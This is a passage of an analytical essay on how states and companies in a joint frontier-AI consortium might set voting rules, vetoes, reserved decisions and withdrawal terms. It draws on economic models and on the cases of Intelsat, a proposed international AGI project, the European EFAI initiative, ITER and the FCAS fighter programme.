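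In AI, the risky option might be an unusual training method that could help one partner's products but not the other's. If both must consent to continue, they may abandon it too soon. Strulovici's remedy is a voting threshold that rises on a fixed schedule. The experiment needs only a few supporters to continue at first, but more later, when a good option should have produced more winners.

The case against vetoes is weaker when experiments can go badly wrong. In Strulovici's main model, groups can receive only good news about an experiment. When bad news can also arrive, he finds that they may experiment for too long as well as too briefly. Since group members in his model consider only their own gains, a veto that stops an experiment too early for them might stop it at the right time for people outside the project.

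Anesi and Bowen (2021) find in *Policy Experimentation in Committees* that a committee that can't redistribute any gains among its members will generally experiment inefficiently. If nobody has a veto, being able to redistribute even a small amount makes the best policy achievable. If somebody has a veto, the committee needs to be able to redistribute more. They conclude that vetoes do more to prevent good experiments than limits on redistribution do. This result, too, is about what a committee can achieve, so removing vetoes would not guarantee good decisions.

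A consortium that keeps vetoes therefore needs a way to compensate members who lose from a decision, perhaps with extra computing time or a larger share of revenue. A public consortium whose budget rules forbid such transfers would find it especially hard to reach unanimous agreement.

Some theoretical work supports unanimity. In Freer, Martinelli and Wang's model, the best rule requires unanimity to abandon an experiment midway, although simple majority voting worked better in their laboratory tests.

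### Who is responsible for a joint decision

If two partners both approve a release that causes harm, each can blame the other. Naumov and Tao (2025) study this problem formally in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*. They call someone responsible for an outcome if that person could at some point have prevented it, whatever the others did. They prove that when two parties decide in turn, each knowing what the other has done so far, the only way to avoid shared responsibility is to let one of them decide alone.

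Their historical example is the American colonies, where both the local assembly and the English king or his governor could block a law. Each could have blocked any law that passed, so all were responsible for it. Under a rule of "no release without consent", every partner would likewise be responsible for every release.

Refusals create the opposite problem, an outcome for which nobody is responsible. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), also by Naumov and Tao, uses the example of American Minuteman missiles, which launch only if the president gives the order and two officers turn their keys at the same time. All three people are responsible for a launch, but if an officer doesn't turn the key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because neither officer could have guaranteed a launch alone. By the same definition, if two partners vote at the same time and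 one blocks a release, neither is responsible for the lost benefits.

That conclusion depends heavily on the definition. Most people would hold the refusing partner responsible, and a record of the vote would identify it. The worry about approvals is harder to dismiss. It may be good that neither partner can claim it had no choice about a harmful release. But each may also test less carefully because it expects the other to catch any problem, and two careless approvals could be worth less than one careful one. Requiring each partner to test the model separately before it consents would reduce that temptation, though the partners would pay for some of the same work twice.

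## Weighted votes, supermajorities and reserved decisions

In a seven-state consortium, giving every member a veto lets any one of them hold up the project, while letting one member decide everything gives the other six little reason to pay. Most real consortia therefore combine three arrangements that fall between these extremes. Members may vote in proportion to what they have invested. Major decisions may need a *supermajority*, a share of the votes well above half, often two thirds. The partners may also reserve a short list of decisions for a joint vote while one of them runs the daily work.

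With only two partners, weighted voting amounts to either sole decision or unanimity, so the results for those rules apply unchanged. If Alder holds 60% of the votes and Birch 40%, any threshold up to 60% lets Alder decide alone, and any higher threshold requires both to agree.

With more partners, the outcome depends on who can be combined with whom. Suppose four partners train a model together and hold 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the votes. In that order, they would want to finish when progress reaches 5, 8, 11 and 14. (These numbers are invented.)

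| Rule | Progress at which the project ends |
|---|---|
| More than half of the votes needed to stop | 8 |
| Two thirds needed to stop | 11 |
| Two thirds needed to continue | 5 |

At 8, the two largest partners both want to stop, and their 65% is a majority but falls just short of two thirds. If continuing needs two thirds, the largest partner can end the project at 5 by itself, because the others hold only 60%. Whether the partners vote on stopping or on continuing matters a great deal under a supermajority, as it did under unanimity, but makes no difference under simple majority.

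In this example, the largest investor is the first to want to stop because its larger stake makes it the low-cost partner in Bowen and colleagues' model, assuming everyone has the same effort costs. Votes in proportion to investment therefore give formal control to the partner that already has the most power, the opposite of what Bowen and colleagues suggested. In practice, though, a partner asked to pay for half of a frontier model will probably want about half of the votes.

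### Who writes the proposals

The partner that runs daily work usually drafts the budget and decides which options the others vote on. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) examines how much power such control gives. In its model, one person makes every proposal, and each proposal that passes becomes the fallback for the next round.

When the group is dividing a fixed benefit, a proposer with enough rounds can get exactly the division she wants, whatever the starting point. With n voters and q votes needed, n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, are enough. If nine voters require six votes, she needs at most three rounds. If they require eight, she may need nine. Roughly speaking, this is because she can outvote three of the nine in each round when six votes are needed, but only one when eight are needed. The result doesn't cover unanimity, since nobody can then be outvoted.

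The theorem concerns the division of benefits, so in a shared AI project it applies most directly to revenue or computing time. It applies less directly to scope, because a larger project can suit several partners at once. Still, a two-thirds threshold protects the minority less than it seems to if the managing partner can keep making new proposals. Letting any member put a reserved question to the vote would help, as would limiting how often the partners can reopen it.

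### An experiment with five-person committees

Higher thresholds can also prevent a majority from spending common resources on itself. *Legislative Bargaining and the Dynamics of Public Investment* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2012) tested this in a laboratory. The figures below come from the working paper. The published article has more observations for majority rule, so its figures for that rule may differ slightly. A later correction changed some estimates of how people voted but not the investment results.

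Ninety students at the California Institute of Technology played in committees of five, with 30 students under each voting rule. Each round, a committee received 20 units, which it could invest in a public good, pay out to members or split between the two. Every member wrote a proposal and the computer picked one at random. This proposal took effect immediately under the one-person rule, but needed three votes under majority rule and five under unanimity. If it failed, the committee invested nothing and each member received 4 units.

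The public good was a stock that carried over from round to round. Each round, it paid every member twice the square root of its current size, so a stock of 100 paid each member 20. Committees could also draw down the stock and pay it out. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another, determined by a die roll.

The model predicts more investment when a proposal needs more votes, because a proposer who needs q votes has to care about q members. At a stock of g, one more unit pays each of them 1/√g this round. It also saves the committee a unit of investment next round. All five members share that unit on average, and it is worth only 0.75 today because the game may end. The q members together therefore gain

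q/√g + 0.75q/5

and they stop adding to the stock when this falls to 1, the cost of the unit. Solving for g gives about 1.4 when one person decides, about 30 under majority rule and 400 under unanimity. The last figure is also the best for the whole group. But the model predicts that committees will approach it slowly even under unanimity, because proposers keep some of the money for themselves along the way.

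| Rule | Predicted stock after 10 rounds | Median stock after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 1.4 | 12.5 |
| Majority | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Unanimity | 72 | 63.1 |

A committee that invested everything would have reached 200 units by then, so all three rules did badly by that standard. In the first round, the median committee invested all 20 units under majority rule and unanimity, and nearly all under the one-person rule. Committees then stopped investing or began to spend what they had built. One group under the one-person rule accumulated 80 units in four rounds, and the chosen proposer spent all of it in the fifth. The best committee under majority rule reached 140 after seven rounds and added nothing more.

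Unanimity also made the private payments fairer. Under majority rule, about 80% of them went to the proposer and two others, just enough people to pass the proposal. When committees that required unanimity considered private payments, the proposer's share was 23% and the smallest share was 19%. But unanimity was slower, and 31% of proposals failed, compared with 16% under majority rule.

The evidence is weaker for the later rounds, because a game had only about a 7.5% chance of lasting until the tenth. Unanimity produced significantly more than one-person rule in every round, but majority rule differed significantly from the other two only in the first six. *The Political Economy of Public Debt* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016), which reports a later experiment, again found that larger required majorities led to more public investment, and also to less borrowing.

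Applying this to frontier AI takes some care. The committee members had identical preferences, so none had lower costs than the others or feared the public good. The members could turn the stock back into money, whereas a consortium can't recover computing time it has spent on training. The good produced returns immediately, so they never had to agree on when it was finished. More investment was always an improvement up to 400 units, but a partner that thinks the model is becoming dangerous would not see a rule's tendency to increase investment as an advantage.

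The temptation to divert common resources probably carries over to AI consortia. Members could use shared chips for their own products or national projects instead of the joint model, and a bare majority could vote for this at the others' expense. The experiment supports a high threshold for that kind of decision, but it offers little evidence on the threshold for stopping a dangerous training run.

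### Intelsat's voting rules

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, combined weighted votes, supermajorities and reserved decisions. The United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the arrangement in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

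Voting shares depended on expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. New members could receive at most 17% in total, taken proportionally from the founders, and Forethought gives the resulting minimum US share as 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because reducing 60.1% by 17% leaves 49.9%. The starting share usually given for the 1964 agreement is 61%, which would leave 50.6%. The arrangement was meant to ensure that the United States always kept a majority.

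For fourteen important decisions, the United States needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to its own. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5%, so the Europeans could block a decision if they stayed united. But for some of the fourteen, including the budget, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days, and the three non-European allies then had just enough votes to meet it. Europe could therefore veto the decisions that most affected the system's size for only 60 days.

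An AI consortium could copy this temporary veto, which would give a worried partner time to run tests and argue its case without letting it block the project forever. But two months may be too short for serious safety research, and a majority that knows the veto will expire can wait.

COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, handled Intelsat's daily management and also represented the United States in it. It hired other companies to do the technical work through competitive contracts. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the members signed the interim agreements, so the allies could vote on major contracts only after the project's first stage was under way.

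In return for such favourable terms, the United States had to promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973.

| | Interim rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | About 60%, with a floor just above half | At most 40%, whatever its use |
| Important decisions | US plus 12.5%, falling to 8.5% for some after 60 days | Four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
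| Daily management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 |

The permanent agreement of 1971 also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, but the board of governors ran the system. The agreement's voting threshold for the board ended the United States' veto. With 40% of the votes, the United States could stop any proposal from reaching two thirds, but the other governors could still pass it if no more than two of them sided with the United States.

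Forethought explains that the United States accepted this because it cared most about the early decisions, especially which type of satellite to build, and expected its technological lead to shrink anyway. A country leading in AI might likewise give up later votes for control over the first design, but Forethought notes that it might refuse if it expected its lead to grow.

Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously under the interim rules, so the formal thresholds may have mattered less than they appear to. The rules could still have influenced those decisions, as with NASA's casting decision on the Space Station, because everyone knew who would win a vote. Intelsat is good evidence that allies will join a project in which one country holds most of the votes. It is weaker evidence about disputes over scope, because the members could easily tell when they had achieved their main goal,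 satellite coverage of every continent, in 1969, and they didn't have to worry about the satellites getting out of control.

### An "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this constitution to a project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would then go on to develop superintelligence.

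Forethought proposes a project founded by nine countries. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important suppliers of chips or chipmaking equipment. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and large companies could buy in as non-founding members.

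The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that had agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Non-founding members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would follow equity, except that companies and individuals would get profits but no votes. Every country that had made more than 1% of the investment would have a representative on the board governing the project. The other founders would average less than 2% each, so a small one might not get a seat if they divided their 15% unevenly.

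The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would need the project's approval to train their own models using more than 10²⁷ computing operations, so a member unhappy with the project's scope couldn't easily build its preferred system elsewhere.

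Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. In the main proposal they would also need the support of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition. The treaty's list of major decisions includes choosing the company that gets the development contract, setting constraints on the model's values, and deciding when to deploy a model and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also includes turning away a country or company that wants to join, enforcing the project's agreements and amending the treaty, but not starting or enlarging a training run.

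Forethought wants to give the United States enough control to make the project acceptable in Washington, and its allies enough to prevent one country from controlling superintelligence. It judges such a project desirable only tentatively, and describes its note as work in progress whose specifics are "almost certainly off-base". Its main worries are that the arrangement would be very unusual, that bureaucracy would lead to bad decisions, and that a single project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. It also calls the small founding group unjust to most of the world's population, and defends it only on the grounds that it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

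### Which coalitions could widen or stop it

Under these rules, the United States alone could enlarge or end a training run. The other members together would hold at most 48% of the votes, so they could do neither without American support. The proposal therefore comes close to letting the United States decide the capability level alone.

The allies' influence over major decisions is harder to work out, because voting shares depend on who buys the equity. Companies have no votes, and Forethought doesn't settle whether countries in good standing that haven't joined would have any. The next table shows how far the United States would be from two thirds in four cases, if the threshold counts only equity that carries votes. One "point" is 1% of all the equity.

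| Who votes besides the founders | US share of votes | Extra points the US needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 77.6% | None |
| Countries in good standing | 67.5% | None |
| Countries that have bought the whole 23% | 57.8% | 8 |
| Both groups | 52% | 14.7 |

In the first two cases, the draft treaty would let the United States make every major decision alone. The project would probably begin this way too, since the 23% goes on sale in stages. The allies would therefore be weakest early on, when the developer and the model's basic values are chosen.

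If the threshold counts all equity, including the part without votes, the United States would always need 14.7 more points. If companies had bought the entire 23% and only the founders could vote, those points would have to come from the other founders' 15 points, so any founder with more than about a third of a point would have a veto. The sentence on how to count the votes is unclear, and depending on how it is read, the allies could have no power to block decisions or each have a veto.

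The main proposal's extra test, which requires the support of six of the nine founders, removes most of this uncertainty. The United States would need five allies for any major decision, and any four founders could block one. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands could therefore block a model's deployment, even though they might hold only 7 or 8 points between them. The test gives them far more power than their equity does, and anyone drafting a real treaty from Forethought's text should keep it.

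Two technical safeguards would give the allies further power. The leaders of all founding members would have access to "kill switches" in the project's data centres. Forethought doesn't say whether one country could use them alone. If one could, New Zealand would have more power to stop training than any vote would give it. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. Forethought designed both measures to keep the United States from seizing the project, and they would be poorly suited to an ordinary disagreement, such as whether to train for six more months.

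The allies' best ordinary way to limit capability is a different clause of the draft treaty, under which development will follow a responsible scaling policy that needs a supermajority. Such a policy sets safety conditions that become stricter as models become more capable. If it required a pause at a certain capability level, the United States could not easily vote to continue training past that level. Whether this works would depend on how firmly the members had written the condition before training got there.

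Without such a policy, the allies would have a say in release but not in training. That would suit a cautious ally that mainly wants more testing before deployment, but it would do little for one that fears an accident during training or internal use. The obvious fix is to add training runs above a set size to the list of major decisions. Four founders could then block any large run, which the United States might find unacceptable.

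### One country one vote, shareholders and a monopoly

Some designs called a "CERN for AI" would adopt features of the particle physics laboratory as well as its name. Each member state has one vote in CERN's council, and most decisions need a simple majority, though members try to get as close to unanimity as they can. If the nine founders in Forethought's design voted this way, the United States' share of the vote would fall from 52% to 11%, and any five of the other founders could enlarge or end a training run without its agreement. According to Forethought, the United States kept developing countries and the United Nations out of the first Intelsat negotiations partly because it expected them to want one vote per country. The United States would have at least as much reason to resist that rule for AI. A physics laboratory can use the rule because no member could profit much by controlling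 the results.

Nick Bostrom's 2025 open global investment model leaves development to private companies that sell shares to investors worldwide. The host government would regulate them. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board and the managers decide how large a training run to attempt. Investors with a majority of the voting shares could replace the board and so change the project's scope, but the host government could stop the project by law however they voted. A foreign government with 10% of the shares would have a claim on the profits but very little say over safety, unless the company's charter reserved some decisions for it. This is probably the easiest of these designs to start, because it needs no treaty, and the least useful to a state that wants a veto.

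Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023. It would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Their summary says that member states would support it collectively, but it gives no voting formula. The formula would matter more here than in any other design, because a vote to stop MAGIC would halt frontier development everywhere the moratorium held, while a vote to stop a project with rivals would only let its rivals take the lead. If continuing required two thirds of the votes, members with just over a third could stop the project.

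### The European Future AI Initiative

Europe is setting up a consortium that has not yet settled its voting rules. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes the initiative as a way to combine public computing capacity with private investment.

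The organisers put first-phase resources at more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised about €800 million of this over five years, and Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* names the contributors as the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. Part of their contribution is computing time and engineering help. The seven states are considering adding 100 million graphics-processor hours a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 processors running continuously, which is useful for research but modest for a frontier training run.

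EFAI has two layers. The states plan to pool their computing time in a new European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a type of legal body that EU countries can use for joint digital projects. The EDIC will be the shareholder of the laboratory, a non-profit European company. Libnanews reports that the laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research topics and the rules for allocating public resources. The planned work includes models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for scientific research.

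This is a fairly pure example of the third device, since the owners set the framework and the laboratory decides what to build. If it works as planned, the seven governments will rarely vote on the scope of a particular model. As owners, they could still press the laboratory by changing its leaders or its share of computing time, but it isn't yet clear how many of them would have to agree.

EU law leaves most of that to the members. The decision that created EDICs (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022) requires each one to have at least three member states. Only states that contribute money or something else of value can be full voting members, and others may join as observers. Companies, international organisations and some non-EU countries can become members if the statutes allow it, but the EU states must hold a majority of the votes, however much the others contribute.

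AMD and Schwarz Digits could therefore supply most of the resources and still not outvote the seven states if the states vote together. The states have less protection if they disagree. If companies held 49% of the votes and the seven states divided the other 51% equally, each state would have about 7.3%. The companies and any one state could then outvote the other six under simple majority. The law would allow this arrangement, but nobody has proposed it, and no published account describes the companies as future voting members.

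An assembly of the members has full decision-making power, including over the budget, and appoints a director. The Commission takes part without a vote. If a centrally managed EU programme helps fund the project, the Commission can veto decisions that relate only to the actions it funds. EFAI expects to use some computing capacity provided at European level. Whether this would count as a financial contribution, and so give the Commission a veto, may need a legal answer.

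The law sets no voting threshold for widening or ending a project. Each EDIC's statutes must specify its members' voting rights, describe the project in detail and give an indicative timeline. Because the statutes include the project description, widening the project significantly would probably require amending them. The Commission then has 60 days to object, but only on the grounds that the amendment breaks the rules for EDICs. States can join later on fair and reasonable terms, so an eighth or ninth member could change which coalitions have a majority.

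Outsiders may find it hard to learn what voting rules an EDIC's members have agreed, because the law requires the Commission to publish only some parts of the statutes, and voting rights are not among them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025) set up the Digital Commons EDIC, a consortium for shared open digital tools, for France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The published extracts say that the assembly can wind up the consortium under Article 13 of its statutes, but they don't include that article. They do say that members would divide any remaining assets in proportion to their contributions, or pass them to a successor. EDICs must publish their assembly's decisions within 15 days, so the public can learn that a consortium has ended its project without knowing how many votes that required.

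The Digital Commons EDIC needed less than four months from application to approval. EFAI's organisers expect to name more contributors when operations begin in the second quarter of 2027. Before then they must create both legal bodies, choose the laboratory's leaders and secure the computing time, and each state must complete its national procedures. The organisers haven't settled who supplies which hours, how much of the private contribution is cash, or under what licences the laboratory will publish its models. The founders want both open science and new companies based on the results, and those aims will conflict the first time the laboratory builds something valuable. A majority of states might want to publish it while the partners who paid for most of it want to keep it. That is a good reason to agree on the voting rule before anyone knows what the laboratory will produce.

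## Withdrawing or slowing work as a source of control

Members of a shared project can decide by vote when it ends, but no vote can make them work on it until then. If six members of a seven-state consortium vote to double the size of their model, the seventh can still send fewer engineers.

In Bowen and colleagues' model, a decider loses effective control over time only because it can't set the other partner's effort. Nobody in the model has private information. In an older theory by the economists Aghion and Tirole, by contrast, a person with formal authority may end up following somebody who is better informed. Both mechanisms could operate in a real AI project. The developer that does most of the training also knows most about the model, so a government partner might believe the developer's claim that further work would achieve little.

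In the model, a partner that stops work keeps its stake and receives its full reward whenever the project is completed. A partner that leaves a real project can lose its share, so a threat to leave may be much less believable than a threat to slow down.

### When effort can fall only gradually

When the high-cost partner decides and can't commit, the worked case can end anywhere from 10.1 to 12.0. The range exists because the low-cost partner can plan to stop completely at whatever point both partners expect. Few real partners could stop that suddenly, so Bowen and colleagues also consider a version in which effort can't drop at once below a fraction φ of its previous level. If φ is 0, a partner can stop immediately, as before. If φ is 0.9, it can cut its effort by at most a tenth at once, and if φ is 1, it can't make a sudden cut.

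Consider the decider at the moment when both expect it to finish. If it continues a little longer, the low-cost partner's effort falls from b to φb, but that reduced effort is still worth something. The decider therefore prefers to finish only if the scope is at least

α/(2γr) + φb/r

where α and γ are the decider's own stake and cost. The first term is the scope it would want if working alone, 2.5 in the worked case. The second is the help it can still count on. If both partners expected the project to end below this scope, the decider would want to continue when it got there, and the expectation would collapse.

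The table applies this condition to the worked case.

| Share of effort the low-cost partner can't cut at once (φ) | Smallest scope at which the decider would finish | Where the project ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 10.1 to 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 10.1 to 12.0 |
| 0.75 | 10.9 | 10.9 to 12.0 |
| 0.8 | 11.9 | 11.9 to 12.0 |
| 0.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 16.2 |

Nothing changes until φ reaches about 0.7. From there the bottom of the range rises, and at about 0.81 the only outcome left is the high-cost partner's starting ideal of 12.0. At higher values of φ, the project gets larger than either partner wanted at the start. If the low-cost partner decides, the restriction makes no difference and the project still ends at 8.7.

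Too much of this protection can hurt a high-cost decider. At the start, a project that ends at 16.2 is worth about 6% less to it than one that ends at 12.0. It would even do slightly better than at 16.2 if the low-cost partner decided and stopped at 8.7. But by the time progress reaches 12.0, the high-cost decider's ideal scope has grown, and nothing stops it from continuing.

Bowen and colleagues add a final stage, in which effort is so hard to cut that the partners complete no project. This would happen if the smallest scope at which the decider would finish were larger than any project the partners would begin. However, their equations imply that two partners never reach this stage. Even when φ is 1, the decider finishes at its own stopping point, which is always smaller than the largest project the two would complete. In the worked case, the stopping point is 16.2 and the largest project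 is about 43.7.

The collapse becomes possible if the low-cost partner has a better alternative. At the start, the project is worth about 1.04 to that partner if the scope is 16.2, and at least 1.17 if the project ends between 10.1 and 12.0. A partner that could earn 1.1 elsewhere would therefore join under a flexible contract but refuse a rigid one.

The refinement limits how much a partner can cut its effort at once, but the model still allows many small cuts in quick succession. A partner that could cut its effort by a tenth each day would have a φ of 0.9, yet it could halve its effort within a week. This hardly matters to a decider that compares stopping now with stopping a moment later. A real decider would look further ahead and give a limit on single cuts less weight.

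### Guarantees in an AI project

Bowen and colleagues don't discuss AI, but several ordinary contract terms would make it harder for a partner to cut its effort suddenly. Suppose a developer supplies most of the chips and engineers for a joint model, and a smaller partner has the right to say when training ends. If the developer has reserved the chips for the project until December, it can't threaten to remove them before then. By the figures above, if those chips make up 80% of the developer's effort, the smaller partner would get almost exactly the scope it wanted at the start. If they make up only half, the reservation would change nothing, because the developer could still control the scope by threatening to withdraw the rest of its effort.

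This treats chips and engineers as interchangeable, which they aren't. If only the developer's staff can run the cluster, a guarantee that covers only the chips may be worthless. The developer could lend its engineers to the project and agree not to recall them before a certain date. But engineers who expect to return to the developer have a reason to please it, and the parties to the agreement can check the number of engineers more easily than their effort.

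Notice periods protect mainly against surprises. In the model, the partners know exactly when progress will reach 8.7, so a low-cost partner that owed a year's notice could give it a year before that point. Real partners change their minds after an incident or a rival's release, and then notice keeps the work going while the others look for a replacement. According to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026), OpenAI told SpaceX in August that it would stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor on 12 November, 76 days later. Breach clauses can remove this protection. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI in 2025 after finding that OpenAI's technical staff were using Anthropic's coding tools. Both cases involved a supplier and a customer, but a partner in a joint project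 could depend on another's models or chips in the same way.

All these terms give more control to the partner that contributes less, provided that it wants the larger project. A cautious government that wants to end training early gains nothing from guaranteed chips. It needs a guarantee of safety work, such as a commitment that the developer's testers will stay until they finish an agreed set of tests. Otherwise, a developer that wants to stop testing can let the work almost stop until the government approves the release.

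### What a leaving partner keeps

A partner that might leave compares staying with what it could take away. Suppose progress in the worked case stands at 11 and the high-cost decider wants to continue to 14. Finishing at once would bring the low-cost partner 5.5. Continuing to 14 is worth about 5.2 to it, after effort and delay. If it would leave with *nothing*, it has every reason to stay. It would leave only if it could take something worth at least 95% of its reward for finishing now. (These figures, and those that follow, apply the model's equations to a case that the paper doesn't consider.)

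A partner that would lose everything by leaving could still stay and do very little. If the contract has no penalty for that, it guards only against withdrawal, which is the less likely threat.

*Model weights* change the position most. Suppose both partners expect the project to end at 11, and the low-cost partner may leave at any time with a copy of the unfinished model that is as valuable to it as the joint one. At 8.7, leaving gives it a reward of 4.33, while staying until 11 is worth about 4.27, so it leaves. The other partner, which would want a project of only 2.5 on its own, then finishes too. The right to copy the weights has given the low-cost partner the same result as the sole right to decide, although the contract may call it an intellectual property clause.

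The advantage is small, though. If the copy were worth 2% less than a share in the joint model, the low-cost partner would stay until 11. Partners could easily lose more than 2% if they had to sell competing versions of the same model, but they would lose much less if they planned to use it internally or publish it anyway.

Leaving with *research knowledge* is a weaker threat in the model because the leaver has to start again from zero. A new project alone would be worth 0.63 to the low-cost partner, or 1.25 if what it had learned halved its cost of effort. Staying in the joint project is worth about 2.7 by the time progress reaches 5, so knowledge would have to cut the partner's cost of effort by more than three quarters to make leaving attractive. Savings that large are unlikely in most technologies but may be possible in AI, where a model that was expensive to train can become far cheaper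 to reproduce within a few years.

When a partner leaves and recalls its *trained staff*, the others lose those engineers, though they still have any weights it copied and training methods it learned. The recall therefore harms the project as well as helping the partner that leaves, and the harm is greatest when only a few people understand how the training system works. The threat fades as the project goes on if the other partners learn enough from those people to manage without them.

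The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that outside evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. The companies discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Engineers in a shared training project would need far more access than evaluators do, so restrictions strict enough to stop them from taking knowledge home might also prevent them from doing the work.

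### ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, lost one of its largest partners before construction began. In 1997, the partners were the European Union, the United States, Japan and Russia (McCray 2010). Europe was probably the largest contributor. *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D* (Issues in Science and Technology) put annual spending on all fusion research in the 1990s at about $600 million in Europe, $400 million in Japan and $230 million in the United States.

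The United States was the ITER partner that wanted to spend less. Europhysics News (1998) reported that Congress had ordered the Department of Energy to stop contributing to the project. The country officially remained involved until July 1999, but with hardly any funding. The other three partners signed up for another three years, and in January 2000 they agreed on a smaller machine with more modest goals. Physics Today's *Remaining ITER Partners Settle on an Outline Design* (2000) gives its cost as about $4 billion, half that of the original.

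The American departure probably explains only part of the reduction. Under the formula for teams of identical partners, each member of a team of four would want a project seven times as large as it would want alone, and each member of a team of three would want one five times as large. Losing one partner in four should therefore shrink the project by about 29%. The United States spent less on fusion than Europe or Japan did, so its departure should probably have had a smaller effect than that.

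The other partners were also short of money. According to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, which hosted part of the design work, the ITER Council decided in 1998, the year the United States withdrew, to look for savings because of financial difficulties in the participating countries. The Council might well have chosen a smaller machine even if the United States had stayed.

ITER also fits poorly with the model's prediction about which partner wants a smaller project. The United States spent little and showed little enthusiasm, so under the model it should be a high-cost partner and want the larger project, but it left. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) attributes the withdrawal to concerns about cost and management. Congress had also cut US fusion research by a third in 1995, so the United States may have been trying only to save money, not to influence the design.

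The United States lost little by leaving ITER. By 1998 the partners had completed a technical design and had built and tested prototypes of essential components, and American researchers had taken part in that work. The country rejoined in 2003, when the estimated cost was about $5 billion. According to US ITER's *Project History*, the United States now pays about 9% of construction costs and has access to all of the technology and science. A partner that can return on such terms loses fairly little by leaving. If an AI consortium readmitted former members on the same terms as everyone else, its members might leave during the expensive years.

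Membership didn't guarantee steady work afterwards either. In 2017 the United States cut its annual contribution from $105 million to $50 million while remaining a partner.

### The European combat aircraft

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was a plan by France, Germany and Spain for a new fighter aircraft, accompanying drones, and a "combat cloud" to connect them. Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched it in 2017, and the partners expected it to cost about €100 billion. In June 2026, the French and German leaders gave up on the joint fighter (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*).

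Neither side was clearly the main contributor. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes* describes a 2019 agreement under which the French company Dassault would lead work on the fighter and the European group Airbus would lead work on the drones and the cloud. When Spain joined, Airbus represented the industries of two of the three countries. Dassault still insisted on effective control of the fighter, while Airbus and German industry objected to having less say. The companies also fought over intellectual property and the division of work.

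Germany wanted a less demanding aircraft than France, which needed one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Germany needed neither capability, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz had questioned whether his air force should have a new crewed fighter at all.

The joint scope shrank to the parts the partners had fought over less, chiefly the cloud. After nine years and €4 billion, the partners had no prototype, according to Tech Times' *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (2026). By late 2026, France was planning its own fighter, to fly conventional missions in 2040, and Germany planned to decide in the first quarter of 2027 whether to join the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme or back a separate project led by Airbus.

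Both sides had alternatives if they left the project. Dassault's chief executive said that French companies had all the skills to build the fighter, for well below €50 billion. Germany had ordered American F-35s in 2022 to replace one of its older fleets. The head of the French air force, quoted in Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026), said the FCAS years "haven't been wasted", because French teams would continue their work on stealth, drones and the cloud. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the teams exist. Having such teams also makes a threat to leave believable early in a project, before there is much to lose.

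In Bowen and colleagues' model, partners can finish a project at any stage and collect a reward for the work done so far, so the model would have predicted a smaller joint aircraft. The FCAS partners did not have that option, because a half-finished fighter is useless. An AI project is closer to the model, since partners can usually stop training and use the latest saved version, although it may still need refinement and safety tests.

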